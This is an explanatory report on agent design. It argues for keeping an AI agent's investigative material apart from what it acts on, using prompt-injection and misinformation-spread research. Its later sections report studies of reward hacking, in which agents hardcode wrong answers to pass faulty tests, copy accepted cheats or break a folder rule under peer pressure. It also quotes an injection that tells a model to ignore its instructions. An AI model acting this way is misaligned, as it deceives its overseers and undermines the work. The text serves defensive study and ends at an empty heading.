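# Separating an AI agent's working context from its research context

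## Working context, research context and the reasons to separate them

An AI agent is software in which a language model picks actions and other programs carry them out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any program the model can start with arguments of its choosing, for instance to read a file, search the web or run a command. A request to start one is a tool call. Many agents use tools in the same session both to investigate, which means reading a lot of material of uneven quality and guessing at explanations, and to act, which means changing files, sending messages or restarting services. Separating working context from research context is a design pattern that keeps what such an agent reads and guesses apart from what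 it acts on, and controls what passes between them.

### What the context window holds

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so everything it works from must be in its context window, the text it receives at each call. Engineers measure the window's maximum length in tokens (words or pieces of words). Pirch and colleagues describe how an agent's runtime, the ordinary software around the model, builds this text. An event such as a user's message or a timer activates the agent. The runtime then assembles an opening text from the agent's standing instructions, saved memories, tool descriptions and session history. This text and the user's request start a list of messages, which the runtime sends to the model. The runtime appends the model's reply to the list. If the reply contains a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result and sends the longer list back. This repeats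 until the model signals that the task is complete or the agent reaches its step limit.

The list grows quickly. In a worked example for Anthropic's developers in *Context engineering*, He (2026) has a research agent read eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each, some 329,000 in all. Models also recall details less accurately as the window fills. Developers therefore have the system summarise the list or delete old tool results, or they let the agent write notes to files outside the window. These notes outlast the session and a later session reads them back in, so memory is another way for material to enter the window. Pirch and colleagues warn that a tool's error or an attacker's text can survive a summary and influence the agent's later behaviour. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents, adds that material can enter through tool descriptions, retrieved documents, installed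 skills (written guides to a kind of task) and messages from other agents.

In an invented example, a company's nightly accounts job has stopped partway three nights in a row. The job fetches the day's payments from the bank, matches them to invoices and posts the result to the ledger. The company assigns an agent to fix the problem. The agent may edit the job's configuration file and restart the job, but it must leave the ledger alone. It reads the job's log, the vendor's manual and a forum thread about similar failures. It first suspects that the database has run out of connections, but a test on a copy of the system gives evidence against this. It then suspects that the bank has changed its file format, and it writes a small converter before another test shows that the format hasn't changed. Finally, it finds that the job abandons the download after 60 seconds and that the bank's files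 now take longer than that to download. It changes the limit to 300 seconds in the live configuration and restarts the job.

At the time of that edit, the message list contains the forum thread, the useless converter and both wrong theories, with the instruction about the ledger somewhere near the top. These items belong to two different contexts. Working context is what the agent bases its actions on: its task, plan, permissions and the current state of the systems it may change. Research context is what it gathers and thinks while investigating.

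| Item in the accounts job | Context | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Order to repair the job and leave the ledger alone | Working | The company |
| Permission to edit the configuration and restart | Working | The company |
| Present contents of the live configuration file | Working | A tool call |
| Next step: set the limit to 300 seconds, then restart | Working | The agent's plan |
| The job's log | Research | The job, plus payment references that customers type |
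| Vendor's manual and forum thread | Research | The vendor; strangers |
| The two wrong theories and the reasoning behind them | Research | The model |
| Failed tests and the unused converter | Research | The agent's own tool calls |

The configuration file and the log both arrive as tool results but belong in different contexts, so how an item arrives does not determine where it belongs. The discovery about the 60-second limit is harder to place. It starts as a hypothesis in the research context, but the agent needs it to make the repair, so a design that separates the contexts needs a way to move it into the working context.

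### A formal version, and current practice

Hu Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, states the separation as a rule. In this design a planner first writes the task out as a graph, with steps as nodes and dependencies as arrows. A runtime carries out the steps, and a separate recovery layer deals with failures. Nobody may alter the nodes or arrows of a plan while it runs; any change to them requires a new, numbered version. The system then maintains two contexts:

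- The execution context, C_exec, holds inputs, visible artifacts, the state of the run and the remaining budget. Steps can read it.
- The diagnostic context, C_diag, holds the history of failures, the planner's annotations and earlier versions of the plan. Only the planner and the recovery layer can read it.

While a step runs, the execution context and the diagnostic context share no items (C_exec ∩ C_diag = ∅). Diagnostic material can re-enter the execution context only through the planner, as part of a new plan version. In the accounts job, the step that edits the configuration would receive the file, the new value and its budget, but nothing about connections or file formats. If the edit failed, the recovery layer would examine the failure and try a retry, then a local patch, before asking for a new plan. Hu Wei defends the rule by arguing that when a record of past failures acts as an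 unstated input to later steps, recovery decisions become entangled with execution, and the run becomes harder to predict and audit.

Hu Wei's design proposal contains definitions, a protocol for future experiments and proofs about the state machine, but no implementation or empirical results. Its diagnostic context is narrower than research context as defined above. A step that reads a log passes its output to the next step as an ordinary input, so a line planted in the log could spread without leaving the execution context. The planner also reads everything, and if it accepts a false diagnosis, the next version of the plan will include that diagnosis with full authority. The rule determines where contamination (influence by material that should not have had it, whether hostile, mistaken or merely irrelevant) can cross from diagnosis into action, which is useful mainly if something there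 checks what passes through.

Common practice falls well short of even this. Of 70 open-source agent projects that Hu Wei surveyed, 42 use the plain loop with one growing window. Pirch and colleagues compared four agents with operating systems, which solved a similar problem decades ago by giving each running program its own memory. Programs in a script cannot read each other's memory, so they exchange results through explicit channels such as pipes and files. The agents were OpenClaw, a popular general assistant, and three related agents, which were IronClaw, which prioritises security, Nanobot, which is deliberately small, and NemoClaw, which runs a whole agent inside a sandbox. In all four, tools called one after another share a single context, so the output of one can influence the use of the next. The researchers found no deliberate isolation policy in any of them. Some isolation happens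 by accident when the agent summarises a full window.

One proposal is to give each tool call a scoped context with only the data it needs and explicit channels in and out. The accompanying finding covers open, extensible agents on users' own machines and excludes coding assistants, whose makers control the environment more tightly. Some developers already give parts of a job their own context window. One writer lists subagents with separate contexts among the standard techniques, but presents them as a way to save space.

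A shared window causes trouble of three kinds, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

Prompt injection occurs when a model takes instructions from text in the material the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply.

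Developers have largely fixed a similar fault in older software. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the typed value as a command. David C argues that there is nowhere in a language model to enforce such a guarantee, because the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that system instructions, user requests and tool outputs form one continuous sequence, that only markers tell them apart, and that the model processes all of it through the same attention mechanism. Developers can add delimiters, role labels and warnings, which help but, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*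 (2026), create no hard security boundary.

Models have become much harder to fool. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites an older benchmark of 1,054 cases in which attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded about one time in four. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's 2026 results for Claude Opus 5. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. The tests differ, so the figures can't be compared directly, but the direction is clear. Training has given the attacks in those tests a low success rate, but even a low rate may still be too high for an agent that reads thousands of pages and can edit live systems.

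An attacker needs little access in the accounts job, because a customer can type anything into a payment reference and the log records it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes the same point about cloud systems, whose logs copy file names, request parameters and other strings that outsiders choose. It concludes that a log is an untrusted input once a language model reads it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes work in which researchers used crafted requests to plant misleading telemetry (the measurements and logs a system emits) and steer operations agents into compromising their own clusters. Cleaning the telemetry according to its known structure blocked those attacks without hurting normal performance.

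The general remedy is to limit what such text can cause, whatever its wording. David C relays a simple version, in which a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Trust labels on data offer finer control.

### Mistakes that become premises

Blocking foreign instructions would not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can still reach a tool's arguments even when the agent obeys only its user. If the forum thread gives the wrong units for the time limit, the agent can enter a wrong value while following only the company's instructions. This can happen without an attacker, because the thread's author may have been careless and the agent often makes errors itself.

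In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs in which agents looked for the cause of a fault in a microservice system. They classified the failures behind a set of wrong diagnoses from one agent framework. In 28.0% of the 50 wrong diagnoses with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 34.6% of the 104 with a Qwen model, the agent had kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it, which they call "anchor lock". Misreading the telemetry was much more common, at 86.0% and 61.5%. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) gives an example of the same problem as anchor lock, in which a model immediately settles on high memory use and never considers the network or the disk, despite relevant alerts. For this reason, *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) has several analysts work on an incident in separate sessions with different methods, and counts it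 as corroboration when they arrive at the same mechanism.

Errors can also lead to errors of other kinds. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted wrong answers into a model's history and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when the history contained more wrong answers, beyond the effect of length, and larger models did no better. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which reason at length before answering, so it may matter little for current agents that work this way.

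Some evidence supports keeping failures in view. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered unaided from 56.8% of later errors overall, but from 76.0% when they had already recovered from an error of the same type in the same task, and from 47.5% when the types differed. This supports a shared window less strongly than it seems to, because a type of error that an agent has overcome once may be an easy type. Still, the agent in the accounts job is better off knowing that the file format has not changed, because otherwise it might test for that again.

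The remedy here is to check claims before anyone builds on them, and to pass only the tested results between contexts, without the discarded guesses. How much to pass depends on the step. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) distinguishes between working out what the user asked for, which needs protection from the clutter of the conversation, and judging an approach, which needs both the clean request and the full history.

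### Earlier reasoning that biases later judgment

Suppose the agent has to judge whether its own edit to the live configuration is safe. Its context window could distort the answer even if everything in it is true and free of hostile text.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested this on ten models by holding an action fixed and changing where it appeared. The model rated an action that was in the user's message in a new conversation, in its own earlier turn, or in the same reply as the rating. Models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged code patches, the chance that a working patch scored above a broken one was 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and 0.89 within the same reply. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a prompt injection.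 Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 when the leak was its own. The study used simple datasets and prompts and did not test long sessions with many turns, so the size of the effect in a real repair job is still unknown.

The results of these tests depended mainly on where the patch appeared in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. The stated author mattered more in an earlier experiment. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model that could see its previous answer stuck to it irrationally, but not when the experimenters attributed that answer to another model. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that agents often fail to reject a wrong claim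 in their own reasoning, but reject the identical claim more often when it appears to come from outside. Leaving the claim in place and telling the agent to distrust itself did not produce the same gain.

Neither a filter for hostile text nor a fact-check would reject the agent's argument for the 300-second limit, because the argument is sound but incomplete. The remedy is a judge that has not read the argument, such as a read-only verifier that starts from a fresh context and inspects the configuration file and the job directly.

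## How a false claim spreads through shared context

A false statement in an agent's context window can affect any later step, because the runtime sends it back to the model with every call. Suppose the agent in the accounts job misreads a log line early on and notes that the bank has changed its file format. The converter, its tests, the session summary and anything the agent saves to long-term memory can then rest on that misreading. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, warns that repeated self-review may entrench an early bias like this.

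### Inside a single agent

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Trivedi showed language models a digital forensics examiner's interpretation of Windows' last-access times for files. The interpretation rested on the unsupported premise that Windows 10 stops recording these times by default. Most of the models confirmed it, although they had enough information to dispute it. A timeline based on that interpretation would contain the error but not the premise behind it, which makes such errors hard to trace.

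Becker and colleagues also measured how much a false premise lowers accuracy. They gave three open-weight models a passage that pointed to a wrong answer, then asked the question. Accuracy fell by 0.12 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and the type of question. Irrelevant passages and empty filler lowered it by at most 0.06 in all but one case, and the style of the false passage made little difference. For these short questions, then, false material relevant to the task did most of the harm.

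Longer runs are harder to measure. In an appendix to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the researchers manually reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that had built on their own earlier errors. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). They add that judging whether a given step in these tasks was correct is subjective, so the figures are only a rough guide.

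Asking the agent to check itself is a weak remedy. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. One explanation it gives is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-review rarely finds. *When to Intervene?* reports that when agents recovered from a type of error they had recovered from before, they took no more steps than the first time in 79.4% of cases, but such experience doesn't help with an error the agent never notices.

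### A model of spread between agents

Developers often divide a job among several agents, such as a researcher, a programmer and a reviewer, partly hoping the agents will catch each other's mistakes. Each agent has its own context window, but the runtime copies other agents' messages into it, so separate windows are not enough to keep contexts separate. These messages can spread rule-breaking as well as false beliefs.

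Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat the spread of one false claim as an epidemic. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or implies it, or if its conclusion would fail without it. Merely repeating the words does not count. The model has four ingredients:

- The adoption probability, s_i(t), is the chance that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. Its average over all agents, S(t), is the claim's coverage.
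- The graph of who reads whom is a matrix A, in which a_ij is 1 if agent j's output enters agent i's context and 0 otherwise.
- Transmission, β, is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- Recovery, δ, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, whether through self-correction, an outside check or forgetting.

From one round to the next, the adoption probability changes as follows:

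s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · f_i(t)

f_i(t) = 1 − ∏_j (1 − β · a_ij · s_j(t))

The first term in the upper line is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim and now picks it up from an agent it reads. The product in the lower line is the chance that none of those agents passes the claim on, so f_i(t) is the chance that at least one does.

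This example assumes that an agent that reads one neighbour holding the claim adopts it with probability β = 0.37, close to the 0.363 that Xie and colleagues fitted to logs of their own attacks on AutoGen, a framework in which all agents share one group chat. If the agent reads three such neighbours, the probability that none of them passes on the claim is 0.63³, or about 0.25, so it adopts the claim with probability 0.75. If four agents all read each other, one starts with the claim and none drops it, the expected share of agents holding it rises from 25% to 53% after one round and 78% after two.

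The model also gives a condition for early growth. While hardly anyone holds the claim, the update is approximately

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) · s(t)

where s(t) lists all the agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged. Repeated multiplication by A eventually scales the list by the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. The claim therefore grows when (1 − δ) + βρ(A) exceeds 1, or more simply when βρ(A) > δ. For four agents who all read each other, ρ(A) is 3. With β = 0.37 and no recovery, coverage should start by multiplying by 2.11 each round, as it does in the first round of the example. Growth then slows because fewer agents are left to persuade.

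The condition fails for a one-way chain. If each agent reads only those before it, the graph has no loops and its spectral radius is zero, so the condition rules out growth for every value of β. Xie and colleagues define their chains this way, and in the runs that calibrated the model, each of five agents passes its output only to the next. LangChain, one of the frameworks they tested, also had four roles that passed work only forward, yet a planted claim reached 89.2% of its agents on average.

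A claim needs loops to keep circulating, but it can travel down a short line of agents without them. Its chance of reaching the end depends on β and the number of links. LangChain's fitted β was 0.985, so with one attempt per link, a claim that starts with the first of four agents reaches the last with probability 0.985³, or about 0.96. With β = 0.37, the probability would be about 0.05. In graphs that do have loops, the threshold condition is too easily met, because the fits to attack logs put δ between 0 and 0.02. CrewAI easily meets it, although disguised attacks on that framework succeeded only 42% of the time. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

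The 0.75 estimate has two further weaknesses. The model fitted the calibration runs closely, but the agents in those runs only had to repeat a meaningless random codeword, which tests copying rather than belief. On the attack logs, the mean squared error was 0.029, a typical miss of about 17 percentage points. The formula also assumes that each neighbour makes an independent attempt to pass on the claim. An agent with a good reason to reject a claim might reject it as easily after hearing it from three neighbours as from one, which would make 0.75 too high. It might also take the neighbours' agreement as evidence for the claim. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents tend to move towards an apparent consensus, and that agents sharing a base model tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

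### Experiments on six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how far an error travels by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the standing instructions of the first agent in each of six frameworks. In a separate experiment, they inserted a false claim into one message, as an attacker could, and counted the tasks whose final result contained it. The ranges below cover three sets of tasks (general knowledge, data analysis and mathematics), with 60 runs for each.

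| Framework | Who reads whom | Agents that adopted the notice in the instructions | Tasks spoiled by a plain claim in a message | Tasks spoiled by a claim framed as policy or a helpful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | One-way chain | 89.2% | 0–3.3% | 85.0–96.7% |
| MetaGPT | One-way chain | 100% | 5.0–46.7% | 98.3–100% |
| LangGraph | Star around a supervisor | 100% | 0–11.7% | 100% |
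| CrewAI | Star around a manager | 100% | 0–3.3% | 31.7–51.7% |
| AutoGen | Everyone reads everyone | 100% | 0–5.0% | 95.0–100% |
| CAMEL | Everyone reads everyone | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The five results of 100% are less alarming than they sound because agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions, which gave the notice an authority that an ordinary mistake or a web page lacks. The experiment shows how far a claim spreads once an agent has accepted it. A plain claim in a message usually did not spread, but adding wording such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin" was enough to make it spread in most frameworks. The teams' reviewers or quality checkers did not reliably stop it. A reviewer who reads only the team's own messages has little to check them against. Xie and colleagues do not name the model that ran the agents, so it is unclear how well a current model would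 resist the same wording.

In the two star-shaped frameworks, a false claim spread much further when it was planted in the coordinator than in a worker. In LangGraph, a claim planted in the coordinator reached 100% of the system, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7%. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. Workers communicate with each other mainly through the coordinator, so a worker's claim spreads only if the coordinator accepts it. This favours using workers to read web pages and logs, and checking their reports before they reach the coordinator.

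Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, because later work turns an early error into assumptions, code and test criteria that all agree with each other. Their evidence is weak. They counted the rounds of contaminated output that had built up before someone intervened, and found 1.0 for intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This count rises with delay almost by definition, and it does not show whether the correction worked.

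*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) gives better evidence that errors persist. In its experiments, each agent held part of the evidence, and the group had to work out the facts together. One agent lied about a key piece it held, and honest agents sometimes kept relaying the false evidence after the liar had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own weakened the false consensus, but the group became uncertain instead of finding the right answer. The paper advises designers to distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition, which requires a record of where each claim came from.

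### Screening claims by their lineage

Xie and colleagues built such a record into a screening layer that intercepts messages between agents. The layer splits each message into small, separately verifiable claims and compares each one with a lineage graph, which stores earlier claims, their sources and the support or contradiction between them. Claims that follow from confirmed entries go through. If a claim contradicts a confirmed entry, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed rewrites, the layer removes the contradicted claims and lets the rest through so that the job does not stall.

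Most new findings neither follow from nor contradict the confirmed entries. The layer's fastest setting tags these as uncertain, forwards them, and keeps them out of the confirmed record. The balanced setting looks for outside evidence when the claim comes from an influential agent, such as a coordinator or a summariser, and the strict setting does so for every uncertain claim. In the accounts job, the claim that the bank has changed its file format could still reach the agent that edits the configuration, but it would be marked as unconfirmed.

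The researchers tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. GPT-4o-mini split the messages into claims and judged the evidence, and a small DeBERTa classifier compared new claims with old ones. Averaged over all frameworks and attacks, the final result was free of the planted claim in 89% of runs with the fastest setting, 93% with the balanced one and 94% with the strict one. When agents instead reviewed their own messages before sending them, the average was 32%. Some LangGraph results were much lower than the layer's averages. The strict setting protected only 45% of LangGraph's general-knowledge runs against a false security alert, and the fastest protected 20% of its data-analysis runs against a claim framed as policy.

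When the strict version could not block messages, it kept only 3.1% of runs clean, about the same as no defence (2.2%), so detecting false claims had almost no effect by itself. When it judged whole messages instead of single claims, it kept 40% clean. The defence's fastest setting, which also uses the fewest tokens, gives most of the benefit without looking up outside evidence. It takes 150 seconds and about 20,800 tokens per task, compared with 215 seconds and 56,300 tokens for the strict setting and 41 seconds and 7,400 tokens for an undefended run.

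The layer mostly slows a claim's spread rather than stopping it. In LangGraph, the fastest setting cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and final coverage dropped from 80% to 18%. Fitted recovery was zero, so the model still predicts growth, and the claim might spread further in a much longer job. The layer also verified claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. Real investigations often lack one, as may happen when the fault is unfamiliar.

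### Why errors shrank in other chains

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors became less common as work passed along a chain of agents. They had agents answer questions on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, in 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version. A scoring system split every answer into claims and rated each claim from 0 (fully supported by reference facts) to 1 (not supported at all). In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

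Some of that fall comes from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's average score equals the first position's average to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the third position's, so the main runs seem to have always used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA last. When the researchers varied the order, chains ending with LLaMA finished at 0.263 or 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338. GPT-5.3 had scored about 0.418 in first place, so going last instead of first lowered its score by roughly 0.09. That is a little over half of the reported fall, which suggests that rewriting did remove errors.

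Jamshidi and colleagues' score, however, averages over everything in an answer, whereas Xie and colleagues measure adoption by counting the agents that hold one particular claim. An agent can therefore improve the score by deleting a doubtful sentence or making it vaguer, even if another false claim survives the whole chain. Of the claims that Jamshidi and colleagues traced from one agent to the next, the next agent corrected 35.2%, weakened 19.4%, deleted 11.4%, left 21.3% as false as before and made 7.3% worse. The last two groups, more than a quarter of the traced claims, would count as adopted under Xie and colleagues' definition. Factual accuracy also slipped from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later agents removed or distorted true statements.

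The agents' tasks also differed. Jamshidi and colleagues had every agent improve an answer to the same general-knowledge question, so a later model could use its own training to correct an earlier one. In Xie and colleagues' frameworks, agents with different roles used each other's output in their own part of the job. No model can know from training whether a particular team's data source has moved. An agent repairing a company's systems usually can't rely on its training to correct such claims either, because most of what it needs to know about those systems comes from its context.

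Finally, Jamshidi and colleagues' headline figures concern mistakes that the models made unprompted, while Xie and colleagues planted theirs. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared both conditions in one system, where six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max exchanged answers for five rounds. The rate of false claims in the last round was 0.94 times that in the first without interference, 1.28 times when one compromised agent planted false claims at the start, and 1.45 times when the experimenter biased the system's fact-checker towards accepting them. The decline in the runs without interference means little on its own, because their average error rate was only 0.018. Still, the comparison suggests that a team's ability to correct its own mistakes does not predict how it will handle a planted one.

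Becker and colleagues tested groups of honest agents in which some had read a false passage. To separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having several agents, they compared three agents debating a question with three copies of the same model answering separately and taking a majority vote. When one of the three had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was worse by 0.07 to 0.12. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter, but it dissented more often and so had more chances to win others over. When two or three agents had read the passage, debate usually did better than the vote, by up to 0.24.

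Research agents that read different sources should reach their conclusions separately before comparing them, so that the others can outvote an agent misled by a bad source. This fails when most of them read the same bad page. A simpler measure, a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable, helped in both situations. It recovered up to 0.18 of accuracy under voting, with no significant loss when the passage was true.

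## How rule-breaking spreads through shared records

Shared context also contains examples of how other agents have behaved. Suppose the agent in the accounts job searches the company's old repair tickets and finds that another agent once cleared a similar failure by editing the ledger. The ticket shows the agent a method that worked for breaking the rule about the ledger, and its "resolved" status suggests that the company accepted the result. Neither a filter for hostile text nor a fact-check would stop the ticket, because it contains no instructions or false statements.

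Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the work. They have studied it mostly in programming tasks.

### An impossible test and a file of teammates' work

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Vaid preregistered the design and analysis of each experiment. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to write ABORT and explain why if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. Agents cheated by writing code that gave the wrong answer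 the test expected.

Each agent worked in its own copy of the task. In the team conditions, it could also open a shared file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, each entry was labeled "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. When a test was faulty, this check accepted cheats and rejected correct programs.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. This gap may exaggerate the effect of the example, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too. Vaid also ran experiments with planted records, which avoid this difficulty. In these, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when the record contained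 no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one. Two other OpenAI models showed the same pattern: an accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%.

The 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, and Vaid traced most of this kind of difference to a single sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it. In the live teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work, so cheating began without an attacker or an example to copy.

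Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model whose agents followed the rule in every case. When they could see a cheat that had been accepted, they reported the faulty test all 84 times.

### Approval, rejection and warnings

A teammate's cheat could influence an agent in two ways. It may act as permission by showing what the system tolerates, or it may supply a method that works. Vaid separated these effects by keeping the cheat the same and changing what surrounded it. All the figures below are for gpt-5.6-luna.

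| What Vaid added | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note above the accepted cheat admitting that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| An honest agent's abort note in the record, with the cheat accepted | 96% | 93% |
| The cheater's endorsement in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 63% |
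| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two honest warnings in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 76% | 2.5% |

The label clearly matters, and agents often wrote in their reasoning that they copied a cheat because it had been accepted. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, which is hard to explain by permission alone.

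This limits what a reviewer can achieve. In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each of 172 new workers then saw one of these cheats in the record with the reviewer's label attached, and 59 of them cheated. Some of them might have cheated without the example, given how many agents cheated in the first round of the live teams. Still, the code of rejected cheats stayed in the record, where the next agent could read it. Vaid did not test removing rejected cheats from the record and leaves that for future work.

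Warnings worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than after. Among agents that read a warning naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record labeled it as accepted. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before the label is applied.

*AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa), a study by the security company Check Point, also found that teammates' conduct led an agent to break a rule when their arguments did not. The agent needed a file from a folder its instructions told it not to open, and it read a board of updates from ten scripted teammates. When the teammates argued for opening the folder, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%, so a filter that removed persuasive messages would have increased violations. When the agent instead saw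 teammates reverse their position, violations rose from 44% with no reversals to 98% with eight. Unlike Vaid's agents, this agent never named a teammate as a reason in more than 400 violations, so someone reading its reasoning would not have found the cause.

Examples can also improve conduct. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models on recommending suppliers under an environmental regulation that made the lawful choice nearly twice as expensive. With weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast followed the regulation in 8% of trials. After news that another company had paid a fine, it did so in 92%. News that a peer had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant in only two models. An agent that cannot see what happened to others therefore misses examples that deter rule-breaking as well as those that encourage it.

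Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so spread on this scale depends heavily on the task.

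Honest failures also increased cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of the agents given an empty record. A log of failed attempts can keep an agent from repeating them, but it can also lead the agent to conclude that no permitted approach will work.

### Starting again with written notes

Vaid came close to testing the separation of contexts directly in two experiments, which gave agents a second problem with an empty record and measured whether earlier exposure still affected them. In one experiment, agents moved on to the second problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. In the other experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes,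 and the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents per condition, that seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

A fresh context thus removed most, and possibly all, of the effect of exposure. It did not reduce the remaining 32%, which came from agents that had never seen a cheat. Separation protects an agent from bad examples but does not remove the temptation in the task itself.

The handover also removed the teammate's code, its label, the agent's own cheat and the reasoning behind that cheat at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The agent's own past conduct is a plausible candidate. When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when he presented it as a teammate's. If an agent in the accounts job had once edited the ledger, deleting the other agent's ticket from its context would still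 leave its own edit as an example almost as strong.

The result also does not show that notes are safe in general, because their safety depends on what the first agent writes down and what the next agent does with it. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on. In its experiments, affected agents created files that preserved such an idea through a context reset, although the idea did not spread to agents that had received an explicit warning. If notes describe a cheat as a useful technique, a fresh agent can pick it up without seeing the original conversation. The content of the notes therefore needs checking as well.

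### Code, memory and plans

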